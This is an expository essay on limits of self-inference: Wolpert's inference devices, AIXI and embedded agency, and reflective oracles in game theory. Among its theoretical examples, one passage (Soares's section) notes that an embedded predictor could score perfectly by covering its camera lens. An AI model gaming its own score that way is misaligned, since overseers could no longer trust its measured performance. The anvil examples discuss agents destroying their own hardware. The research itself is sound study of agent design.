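David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist then at NASA, wanted a limit that covered observation, prediction and memory all at once, and that held whatever the laws of physics turned out to be. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with U, the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws permit. An inference device consists of two functions, each of which has a value in every history *u*:

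- The **setup function**, X(*u*), gives the way the device is configured in that history, including the question it has to answer.
- The **conclusion function**, Y(*u*), gives its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

A quantity Γ is anything that has a value in every history and at least two possible values, such as the temperature in Oslo at noon tomorrow. A device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has a setup that guarantees the right answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In every history with that setup, Y must be +1 if Γ equals γ and −1 if it doesn't. For a weather forecaster with a computer, X covers the program, the data and the question "Will it be 12 degrees?", and Y is what she concludes after reading the screen.

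Wolpert included the forecaster because he thought an output means nothing until somebody interprets it. If a camera films a falling tree but encrypts the film so that the scientist cannot decode it, she has not observed the tree fall. Polanyi made a similar point about formal systems and concluded that the person who uses a system always contributes something from outside it. Wolpert puts that person's brain inside the universe with the equipment, so that her question is part of X and her answer is Y. His proofs use nothing else about her, so they apply whether or not understanding involves something more, as Polanyi believed it does.

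Every device fails to infer at least one quantity. Let Y be the device's conclusion, either +1 or −1, and let Γ = −Y. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that gives the right answer to "Is Γ equal to +1?" With that setup, Y would have to be +1 exactly when Γ is +1, which is exactly when Y is −1, and no history satisfies this.

Wolpert uses a predicting computer to show what this means for Laplace's demon. Suppose that a computer in a deterministic, classical universe displays yes or no at noon on Monday. Let H be the set of all states that the universe could be in at noon on Tuesday if the computer displays yes. On Monday morning, the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon on Tuesday. If it displays yes, the universe will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If it displays no, the universe will be outside H, because classical laws do not turn two different states into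 the same one, so that answer is wrong too.

The computer would still fail if it had more time, if it could compute things no Turing machine can, or if somebody wrote the correct answer into its program. A similar construction works for questions about the past, so no device can remember everything without error either.

Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense." The sense is limited because the computer fails only on a question about its own display. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, a 2017 restatement of the results, includes a proof that for any quantity with at least three possible values, some device can infer it, though no single device can infer everything.

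This positive result is weaker than it sounds, because Wolpert's definition of inference is very lenient. A device could be set up to ask "Is the door open?" only in histories where the door is shut, and "Is it shut?" only in histories where it is open. It could then answer no every time and always be right, so it would count as inferring whether the door is open without having learned anything about the door. The devices in Wolpert's proof work in much this way. The same leniency strengthens the impossibility results, because even devices with this much help must fail.

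### Two devices that try to infer each other

A second device can infer the quantity that the first cannot infer by reading the first device's display and reversing it. But Wolpert proved that two devices cannot infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

He illustrates this with a grid of particle pairs. Each pair has a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin points up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its conclusion is the spin of the purple particle. The yellow device's setup is a choice of column, and its conclusion is the spin of the yellow particle. In the smallest example, the two spins in each pair could compare like this:

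| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | same | same |
| Row 2 | opposite | opposite |

The purple device can infer the yellow device's conclusion. Whichever column the yellow device has, the purple device correctly answers "Does the yellow spin point up?" with row 1 and "Does the yellow spin point down?" with row 2. The yellow device could infer the purple device's conclusion only if some column contained only opposites, but every column crosses row 1, where every pair is the same. The same conflict occurs in a larger grid.

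The general proof uses the same crossing point. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible. The argument also rules out a ring of three or more devices, each inferring the next, if all their setups can occur in any combination.

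Devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. Suppose a single switch controls two devices, which always give the same answer when it is on the left and opposite answers when it is on the right. Either device can use the left position to answer "Did the other one answer yes?" and the right position to answer "Did the other one answer no?" The theorem therefore applies only to pairs whose setups are independent.

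Wolpert also defined strong inference, in which one device can force another into any setup and still correctly report the other's conclusion. This resembles a computer that can run another computer's program on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, device 2 would have a setup that guaranteed their conclusions differed, and device 1 could force device 2 into that setup while guaranteeing their conclusions agreed, which is a contradiction. So a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

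### Limits that depend on the laws of motion

Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of physics, but they rule out only mutual inference and the inference of specially constructed quantities. An observer can also be unable to learn ordinary facts about another object because of how physical interactions work. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) shows this in a deterministic world of classical particles, where the observer is also made of particles. The observer records information only in the positions of its particles, like a pointer on a scale, and has no direct access to its own momentum.

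For example, suppose an object has position *q* and momentum *p*, and the observer's pointer has position 0 and momentum P. One interaction that classical mechanics permits moves the pointer to *q* but changes the object's momentum to *p* − P. If *q* = 3, *p* = 5 and P = 2, the pointer ends up at 3 and the object's momentum drops to 3. The observer now knows the object's position, but it has changed the object's momentum by an amount it doesn't know.

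Fankhauser and colleagues proved that such an observer can learn two quantities together only if their Poisson bracket is zero. The Poisson bracket is an expression in classical mechanics that is zero for the positions of two different particles but not for the position and momentum of the same particle. In 2004 the physicist Robert Spekkens had reproduced many features of quantum theory by assuming this restriction on knowledge, which Fankhauser and colleagues derived from the laws of motion and from what the observer can read of itself.

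An observer that could also read P would know how much it had disturbed the object, and could allow for that. In *The View from Within*, a preprint from August 2026, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves examine observers whose record is their entire physical state. Even such an observer can learn at most half of the object's variables through repeatable measurements if it has only partial information about the starting states of its instruments. A measurement is repeatable if making it again would give the same result. Gonda and colleagues also find that observers generally face more severe limits when they predict an object's later state than when they work out its earlier one.

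These results partly support Fink's suspicion that a predictor inside a classical world could allow for its own effects. Whether it can do so depends on how much of its own state it can read and how much it knew about its instruments beforehand. No interaction in this model can supply the missing initial information, because none can turn a starting state into a more informative one.

### What an outside observer escapes

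Suppose a technician outside the three-bit world has three bits of memory, all set to 0, and copies the world into them. She can distinguish all eight of the world's states, including the four pairs that the observer inside it could not tell apart. She can also find out whether that observer has property D and infer the opposite of the observer's conclusion.

The technician is still part of a larger system. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* says that an observer belongs to the system under study if its interaction with the rest changes it too much to ignore. The technician's three-bit memory and the three-bit world together have 64 possible states, but her memory has only eight, so by Breuer's theorem she can't distinguish all 64. She also can't observe a property like D in herself, and she can't infer a certain quantity because it is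 the opposite of her own conclusion. Aerts observes that bringing in another observer to check her only starts an infinite regress.

But she doesn't need to distinguish all 64 states to describe the three-bit world, just as Polanyi's physiologist can leave himself out of his account of the seeing man. Wolpert's theorem also implies that if she can infer the conclusions of the observer she is studying, and their setups are independent, that observer can't infer her conclusions.

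In a non-peer-reviewed 2026 preprint, Dovid Gurevich claims to derive Breuer's result from weaker assumptions. He also claims that only an external observer can consistently observe a complete quantum system, and that no finite group of observers watching one another can take its place. If he is right, nobody can observe the complete state of the universe, because nobody is outside it. Breuer's theorem alone does not establish this, because it leaves open whether the laws and history of the universe allow two different states in which a given observer is exactly the same.

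## AIXI, an agent defined outside its environment, and its failures when placed inside, from 2000

Breuer's and Wolpert's limits apply to anything that belongs to the system it studies. The best-known definition of an ideal agent avoids them by putting the agent outside the system. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined a theory of prediction with decision theory to define AIXI, a dualistic agent that can learn about any environment a computer program could generate. AIXI's main drawback, according to Hutter, is that it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. But much of the theory of embedded agency began with the question of what goes wrong when something like AIXI runs on a machine inside the world.

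### How AIXI chooses an action

On each turn, AIXI sends an action, *a*, to its environment, which returns a percept, *e*, consisting of an observation and a reward, *r*. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can by the last turn, *m*.

AIXI doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. It follows Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 that simpler programs should start with more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The weight that AIXI gives to a whole series of percepts, if it takes a certain series of actions, is

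ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The program *q* reads the agent's actions in order and outputs a percept after each one, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. The sum covers every program that would output exactly these percepts in response to these actions. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what has happened.

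On turn *k*, AIXI picks its action by this rule:

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ is the weight of one possible history, from the first turn to the last.
- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the reward the agent would collect in that history from now on.
- Σ_eₘ adds up the results for every possible last percept.
- max_aₘ takes the best last action. The dots stand for the same two operations on each earlier turn.
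- argmax_aₖ picks the present action with the highest total.

For example, suppose AIXI controls a robot with a green button, a red button and ten turns left. Only two programs still fit its history. On program A, which is 10 bits long, green earns half a point and red earns nothing. On program B, which is 12 bits long, green earns half a point and red earns a whole point. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives A an 80 per cent chance and B a 20 per cent chance. If it presses green every time, it gets 5 points. If it tries red first, it finds out which program is right and can press the better button from then on. It then gets 4.5 points on A and 10 on B, or 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6 on average, so it tries red. If it had only one turn left, it would press green, because it could not use what it learned from red.

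### Why it became the reference definition

AIXI is a single formula that specifies how to learn, how to plan and when to experiment. No agent collects more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity as in AIXI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that AIXI is optimal in this average sense and doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg used the same average to define a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, though they acknowledge that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

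The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, even for an agent that really is outside its environment. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but generally not of what it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic" prior that keeps the agent from trying alternatives. Suppose the agent is initially 99 per cent sure that if it ever moves, it will get no reward again. If sitting still gives 0.3 points a turn and the maximum is 1, the expected reward for moving is at most 0.01 a turn. The agent therefore sits still for ever and never finds out that it was wrong. An unlucky choice of U can produce such a prior, because U determines which programs are short.

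### Where the outside standpoint comes in

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. AIXI's definition puts it in the player's position in three ways.

AIXI's policy is the rule that fixes its action for every possible history. Percepts can change which action AIXI takes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. Because the formula has a "max" at every later step, AIXI plans as if it will still exist then and still choose the best action.

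AIXI is uncomputable, but its hypotheses are programs, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. Any predictor that can learn every computable environment must be uncomputable, by an argument like Turing's proof about the halting problem. If a program could calculate AIXI's predictions, a second program could run the first and always print the bit rated less likely. AIXI would then never learn to predict the second program, which is a computable environment.

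No hypothesis in AIXI represents the agent's own hardware as its hardware. Each hypothesis is a program *q* that receives the agent's actions as input and doesn't produce them. It could describe the agent's computer transistor by transistor, but not as the machine that computes the agent's next action.

### The anvil

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. *Anvil Problem* quotes his reason, that AIXI can't conceive of an outside event changing how it computes.

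Suppose the robot with the two buttons runs an approximation of AIXI on a computer in its head, and an anvil hangs above it on a rope. Leaving the rope alone replaces pressing the green button, and pulling it replaces pressing the red one. With the same two programs and numbers as before, pulling is worth 5.6 points and leaving the rope alone is worth 5, so the robot pulls. The anvil falls and crushes the computer, which neither program predicted, and the robot gets no points.

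AIXI can consider a better hypothesis, program C, in which every percept after the pull is blank and brings no reward. If C is 12 bits long, its probability is one in six, which reduces the value of pulling to about 4.7, and the robot leaves the rope alone. If C is 13 bits long, its probability is one in eleven, the value of pulling is about 5.1, and the robot pulls. So AIXI has a reason to protect its machine only if its experience happens to favour programs like C. Even under C, the agent keeps choosing actions after the percepts go blank. C predicts the right rewards but omits that the machine under the anvil was making the choices.

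Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) discusses whether AIXI could be trained not to destroy its own computer. One speaker points out that punishing AIXI after it has dropped an anvil on the computer would be too late. The other relays Hutter's suggestion that a human could watch AIXI and reduce its rewards as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI would then learn to expect less reward from lifting anvils, but whether it would also learn to avoid other ways of destroying its computer depends on how it generalises.

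Readers of the dialogue proposed ways AIXI might learn that it can die. One imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different places. Each time it lost a machine, it would lose its sight and movement there, and it could work out what losing all of them would mean. Another reader said that this sort of mistake would have maimed or killed his own children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without an idea of death but eventually arrives at one. Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI *will* drop the anvil is therefore too strong, although AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee that it won't.

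Damage that spoils the agent's choices but leaves its senses intact is a harder case. Someone offers the robot 2 points if it lets her remove half its memory. The formula assumes that the robot will choose perfectly afterwards, so the offer looks like reward with no downside. A program could imitate the damage by garbling the robot's actions after the robot has sent them, but the robot may never see any sign of garbling. If it records only the actions that its damaged machine sent, it will find poor choices followed by the results one would expect from them. To notice the damage, it would have to work out what it should have chosen and compare that with the record.

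AIXI's mathematics leaves some room for death. A program may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as the chance that the world ends and the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. Suppose one percept gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, each with probability 0.4, which leaves 0.2 missing. If the missing probability means death, and death has a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.4. An agent that treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst also expects 0.4 if rewards can't go below 0, but only 0.2 if they can fall to −1.

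Bensinger replied that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI. One reader objected that a program can model a whole universe, including parts and times that don't contain the agent. The reader seems to be right, but this doesn't change what AIXI does, because its reward depends only on its percepts.

### An agent that its environment computes

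*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) places the agent inside its environment in two steps. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. On each turn the agent proposes a program for its next self, and the environment determines which program it gets, but an outside device still runs that program. The second step removes this device, so that the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else, and the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

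This leaves no separate actions and percepts, only the successive states of the agent, π₁, π₂ and so on. The value of a history up to turn *t* − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)).

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ sets how much turn *t* counts. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V among those within some length limit. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no "max", because the environment computes every choice the agent makes. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program exercises genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

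Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The agent scores 1 for every moment that the heart survives. Small patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. A 10-by-10 square can be filled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways, and the best agent is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

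In this world, a glider plays the role of the anvil. A starting pattern scores badly if it lets gliders reach the heart, so the best pattern keeps them away if any pattern can, whether or not it contains a self-model. This solves the anvil problem by definition, but in Orseau and Ring's version the designer, instead of the agent, stands outside the grid and has to compare all 10^30 patterns.

The designer also needs ρ, which describes how the universe develops, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about it. They also list questions that their framework lets people ask but does not answer: which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies, and what it means for it to live or die. After the first moment, πₜ may be only a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. The heart could drift out of its original cells, or the window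 could cover the whole grid.

Also, no agent can still do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run, because an environment that can read an agent's code can give that agent no reward and all the others full reward.

Agents that can rewrite themselves face another difficulty, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined in a working paper for MIRI. Suppose an agent must press a button some day, and each morning it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will press it. It can then put off pressing the button forever. An agent that reasons more strictly may be unable to approve even an obviously safe change to its own code because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent.

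### Soares on induction from inside the world

Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objected that anyone who uses Orseau and Ring's definition must already have beliefs about the environment, in the form of ρ. It therefore sheds little light on how an agent inside the world could form such beliefs. He wanted a statement of that problem as exact as Solomonoff's, whose predictor sees one bit at a time and has to guess the next. To state it, someone has to specify three things:

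| | Solomonoff's predictor | A predictor inside the world |
|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | Every program that prints bits | Programs that contain the predictor, though nobody has defined "contain", and the real universe must be among them |
| Score | The logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred | Unclear, because it can alter its sensors and surroundings |
| Weights | Shorter programs count for more | Simpler realities should count for more, but it is unclear how to measure their simplicity |

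The score is a problem because a predictor with a camera could predict its percepts perfectly by covering the lens.

Solomonoff's own solution doesn't work for a predictor inside its environment, because it requires the predictor to be larger than the environment. A smaller version doesn't help much. A predictor that tests every program of up to 20 bits, running each for at most 1,000 steps a turn, has about two million programs to run. It may therefore need two billion steps a turn, and the world that contains it needs at least as many. Every program it tests stops at 1,000 steps, so none runs long enough to simulate that world. As Soares puts it, the predictor assigns "zero probability to its own existence".

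This rules out the true program, but the predictor can still predict well in some cases. If its camera faces a blank wall, a very short program gives all the right percepts. The predictor has difficulty when its percepts depend on processes too large for it to run, including its own thinking.

Soares uses the Heating Up game to show how an agent's thinking can affect its reward. A box holds ten prizes. Action P gets the agent one prize, and action X would break the box open and get all ten, but finding X takes a huge calculation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If one robot outputs X after a long calculation and another outputs X from memory, the first overheats and gets nothing, while the second gets all ten prizes. In Hutter's framework, both robots must get the same reward, because the environment receives only the action and not the heat from working it out.

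The game also raises the question of what an embedded agent could have done. To evaluate X, AIXI feeds X into each program and checks the result. If the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, and in fact outputs P, there is no such input to change. Evaluating X then requires an account of what it would mean for the agent to output X instead, and Soares thought that nobody yet understood this well.

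### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

By 2025 people had often asserted that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but usually without proof. Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct repair. AIXI's hypotheses explain only its percepts. In their variant, joint AIXI, each hypothesis explains the whole history, actions and percepts together, as if one program generated both. The agent still picks its actions by maximising expected reward, but it predicts each percept from this joint distribution:

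probability of *e* = ξ_U(history, *a*, *e*) / ξ_U(history, *a*).

Here ξ_U is Solomonoff's universal distribution, applied to the entire sequence.

As a result, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, the agent waves 90 per cent of the time and always gets a point. On the second, it waves 10 per cent of the time and never gets one. When joint AIXI considers waving, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90 per cent, so it expects 0.9 points. When it considers not waving, it expects 0.1. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 either way, because it doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI follows a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.

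Joint AIXI still isn't one of its own hypotheses, because it is harder to compute than any of them. As a result, no hypothesis correctly describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about such actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

They then prove that the joint predictor can fail in about the simplest environment possible, which returns whatever bit the agent sends. For some series of actions, the probability it gives to the next percept being a copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts falls towards zero. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure. If the copying program is 10 bits long, AIXI always gives the true percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, because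 that program always fits them.

The failure can be fixed by rescaling the joint predictor's probabilities, which can also add up to less than 1, so that they sum to 1. If it gives 0.3 to one bit and 0.5 to the other, dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with random behaviour, but leave the question open. In the copying case, then, the uncorrected predictor fails because it keeps withholding some probability from both bits, not because it comes to favour the wrong one. If the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the predictor keeps assigning some probability to a death that doesn't happen.

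These proofs support only part of what critics have said about AIXI. They show that including the actions in the hypotheses is not enough to guarantee learning. They don't show that joint AIXI would fail, because it might never choose the actions that prevent learning. None of the theorems is about an agent that destroys its own machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that even in a well-behaved environment, joint AIXI's history may fall outside its hypotheses, so it may lack a grain of truth.

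Wyeth and Hutter also assess the other repairs. Orseau and Ring's framework seems to them to capture all the problems of embedding, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The variant Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. It treats its policy and environment as independent, so it is less general than joint AIXI, and it works only if an optimal policy is among those it considers. They prefer reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, so that the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

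## Agents that predict agents like themselves, from 2015

Reflective AIXI, the repair that Wyeth and Hutter prefer, came from work on a problem that AIXI would have even if nothing could damage its machine. Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program can generate an environment that contains a second AIXI. When two AIXIs interact, each one's hypotheses therefore leave out its true environment.

Making both agents more powerful doesn't help. Suppose each gets a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly tells whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Each can then predict every ordinary program, but its opponent also has a halting oracle and so is no longer an ordinary program. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this problem remains for any oracle whose answers are fixed. The best predictor of programs that use the oracle needs a stronger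 oracle, and that predictor cannot fully predict programs that use the stronger one.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had met this difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game, learn about each other by Bayes' law and always do what is best given their beliefs. They proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The proof requires each player's prior beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

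That is hard to arrange, because the others are also responding to their beliefs. It requires a class of strategies that contains the best response to not knowing which strategy in the class one is facing. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects to face one of these strategies does best by cooperating until a defection seems close and then defecting forever, which is itself a strategy in the class.

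The class no longer contains every best response once tit-for-tat is added, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who may be playing tit-for-tat, the best move can be to cooperate straight after the opponent has defected, to see whether cooperation starts again. No strategy in the enlarged class does that, and adding one that does changes the best response again, and so on. John Nachbar in 1997 and 2005, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 2001, proved results that seemed to rule out any large class with a grain of truth.

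### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. They could not both predict correctly by some other method either. If the second player is going to show heads and the first knows it, the first will show heads too, but then the second, knowing that, will show tails.

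A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that both programs can consult. A query to it is a pair (M, *p*). M is a program that may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and that stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The number *p* is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. It is reflective if it obeys these rules for every query:

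- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Each consultation is a separate random event, even if the question is the same.

The obvious threat to such a device is a program that asks about itself and does the opposite. A programmer can write one by quining: M asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*, and there are three cases:

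1. Suppose 1 − *x* is greater than ½. By the first rule the oracle always answers 1, so *x* = 1. But then 1 − *x* = 0, which is not greater than ½.
2. Suppose 1 − *x* is less than ½. By the second rule the oracle always answers 0, so *x* = 0. But then 1 − *x* = 1, which is not less than ½.
3. The only remaining case is 1 − *x* = ½, so *x* = ½. The third rule now applies, and it permits this.

So the program forces every reflective oracle to answer this query with 1 exactly half the time, even though the third rule appears to allow any probability. If M's query used a probability of 0.7 instead, the same steps would give 1 − *x* = 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer 1 exactly 30 per cent of the time.

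In the earlier example, a predictor had to say whether its own answer would be no, and a second machine could easily predict its mistake. No outside observer has that advantage over M, because even one who knows M's code and the oracle's probabilities can say only that M is equally likely to output 0 or 1, which M can also compute.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Showing that one awkward program causes no contradiction is not enough, because the oracle must answer infinitely many queries about programs that consult it about one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle satisfies all the rules at once by turning the question into a search for a fixed point:

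1. Make a list that gives a probability of answering 1 for every query, and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. The numbers can be anything at first.
2. Revise the answers. If the listed probability for M is above *p*, the new answer to (M, *p*) must be 1. If it is below *p*, the new answer must be 0. If it equals *p*, every probability from 0 to 1 is a permitted revision.
3. Revise the programs by following each for one step. If a program starts by tossing a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for its two possible continuations. If it starts by consulting the oracle, weight the continuations by the listed probabilities of the oracle's answers.
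4. Look for a list that is one of its own permitted revisions. Such a list describes a reflective oracle.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, guarantees that a fixed point exists. It applies because the permitted revisions always form an unbroken range and never exclude a value that they approach. A jump like the one in the contrarian's response to forecasts could leave no fixed point, but step 2 fills the gap by permitting every value in between. Because the list is infinitely long, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. The proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, and there is usually more than one.

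### Two players with one oracle

An agent with two possible actions can choose between them with a single query. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375.

It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0 and gets the $20. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle might answer at random, but then either action would do.

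In Matching Pennies, the value of each action depends on the opponent. Let *x* be the probability that the first player shows heads, and *y* the probability that the second does. Heads is worth *y* to the first player and tails is worth 1 − *y*, so its program outputs 1 with probability (*y* − (1 − *y*) + 1)/2, which equals *y*. For the second player, the same formula gives 1 − *x*. The oracle's answer to whether *y* is above one half therefore determines *x*, and its answer to whether 1 − *x* is above one half determines *y*.

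If *y* were above one half, *x* would be 1, so 1 − *x* would be 0, and *y* would be 0. If *y* were below one half, *x* would be 0, and *y* would be 1. So *y* must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning shows that *x* is too. Both players show heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. All the randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

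Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a one-off game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Their model treats the world as one program and an opponent as a part of it like any other, whereas ordinary game theory begins with a list of the players.

### Reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The players above know which world they are in, but a learner has to consider many possible worlds. Solomonoff and Hutter used ordinary programs as the learner's hypotheses. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces these with hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle.

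Some of these programs never stop, so the oracle's rules need a small extension. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must treat it as though it output 1 with some definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 the rest of the time. This divides the missing 0.2, which caused trouble for joint AIXI, between the two outputs. A learner can find the probability of a 1 by repeated halving. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above ½, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above ¼ or ¾, and so on. After ten queries it knows the value to within 1/1,024.

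The learner can therefore work out what each hypothesis predicts and combine the predictions, giving more weight to simpler programs. This calculation is itself a program that consults the oracle, so the learner is one of its own hypotheses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove this, and prove the same for an agent that acts. Such an agent compares actions with a query like the one about the $20. It needs the query because calculating two values to more and more decimal places never establishes that they are exactly equal. When they are equal, the oracle's answer determines which action the agent takes. Reflective AIXI can therefore give a positive prior probability to a world that contains another reflective AIXI, so it has a grain of truth.

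In the copying environment, every second bit repeats the one before, and an adversary may choose the other bits. A predictor that belongs to its own class can also learn to predict the copies there, which the predictor in joint AIXI could not. Kusum considers a hypothesis that is certain of each copy and uses the reflective predictor's own probabilities for the adversary's bits. This hypothesis is allowed because the predictor is in the class. If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most 20 bits. Both lose the same amount on the adversary's bits, so the whole difference comes from the copies. The predictor loses 1 bit each time it gives a copy a probability of only one half, so it can do that at most 20 times, however the adversary plays.

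Wyeth and Hutter doubted that their corrected predictor could do this when the regular part of the environment is partly random. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor can. If a rule fixes only a range for the probability of some bits, the predictions for those bits approach that range, whatever process produces the other bits.

### Learning to play against equals

Agents that have a grain of truth may still fail to learn to play well, and the results depend on whether they know the rules of the game. For known repeated games, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to their agents. Nine years later, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, pointed out that the earlier paper had not proved this, and supplied the proof.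 With probability 1, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian.

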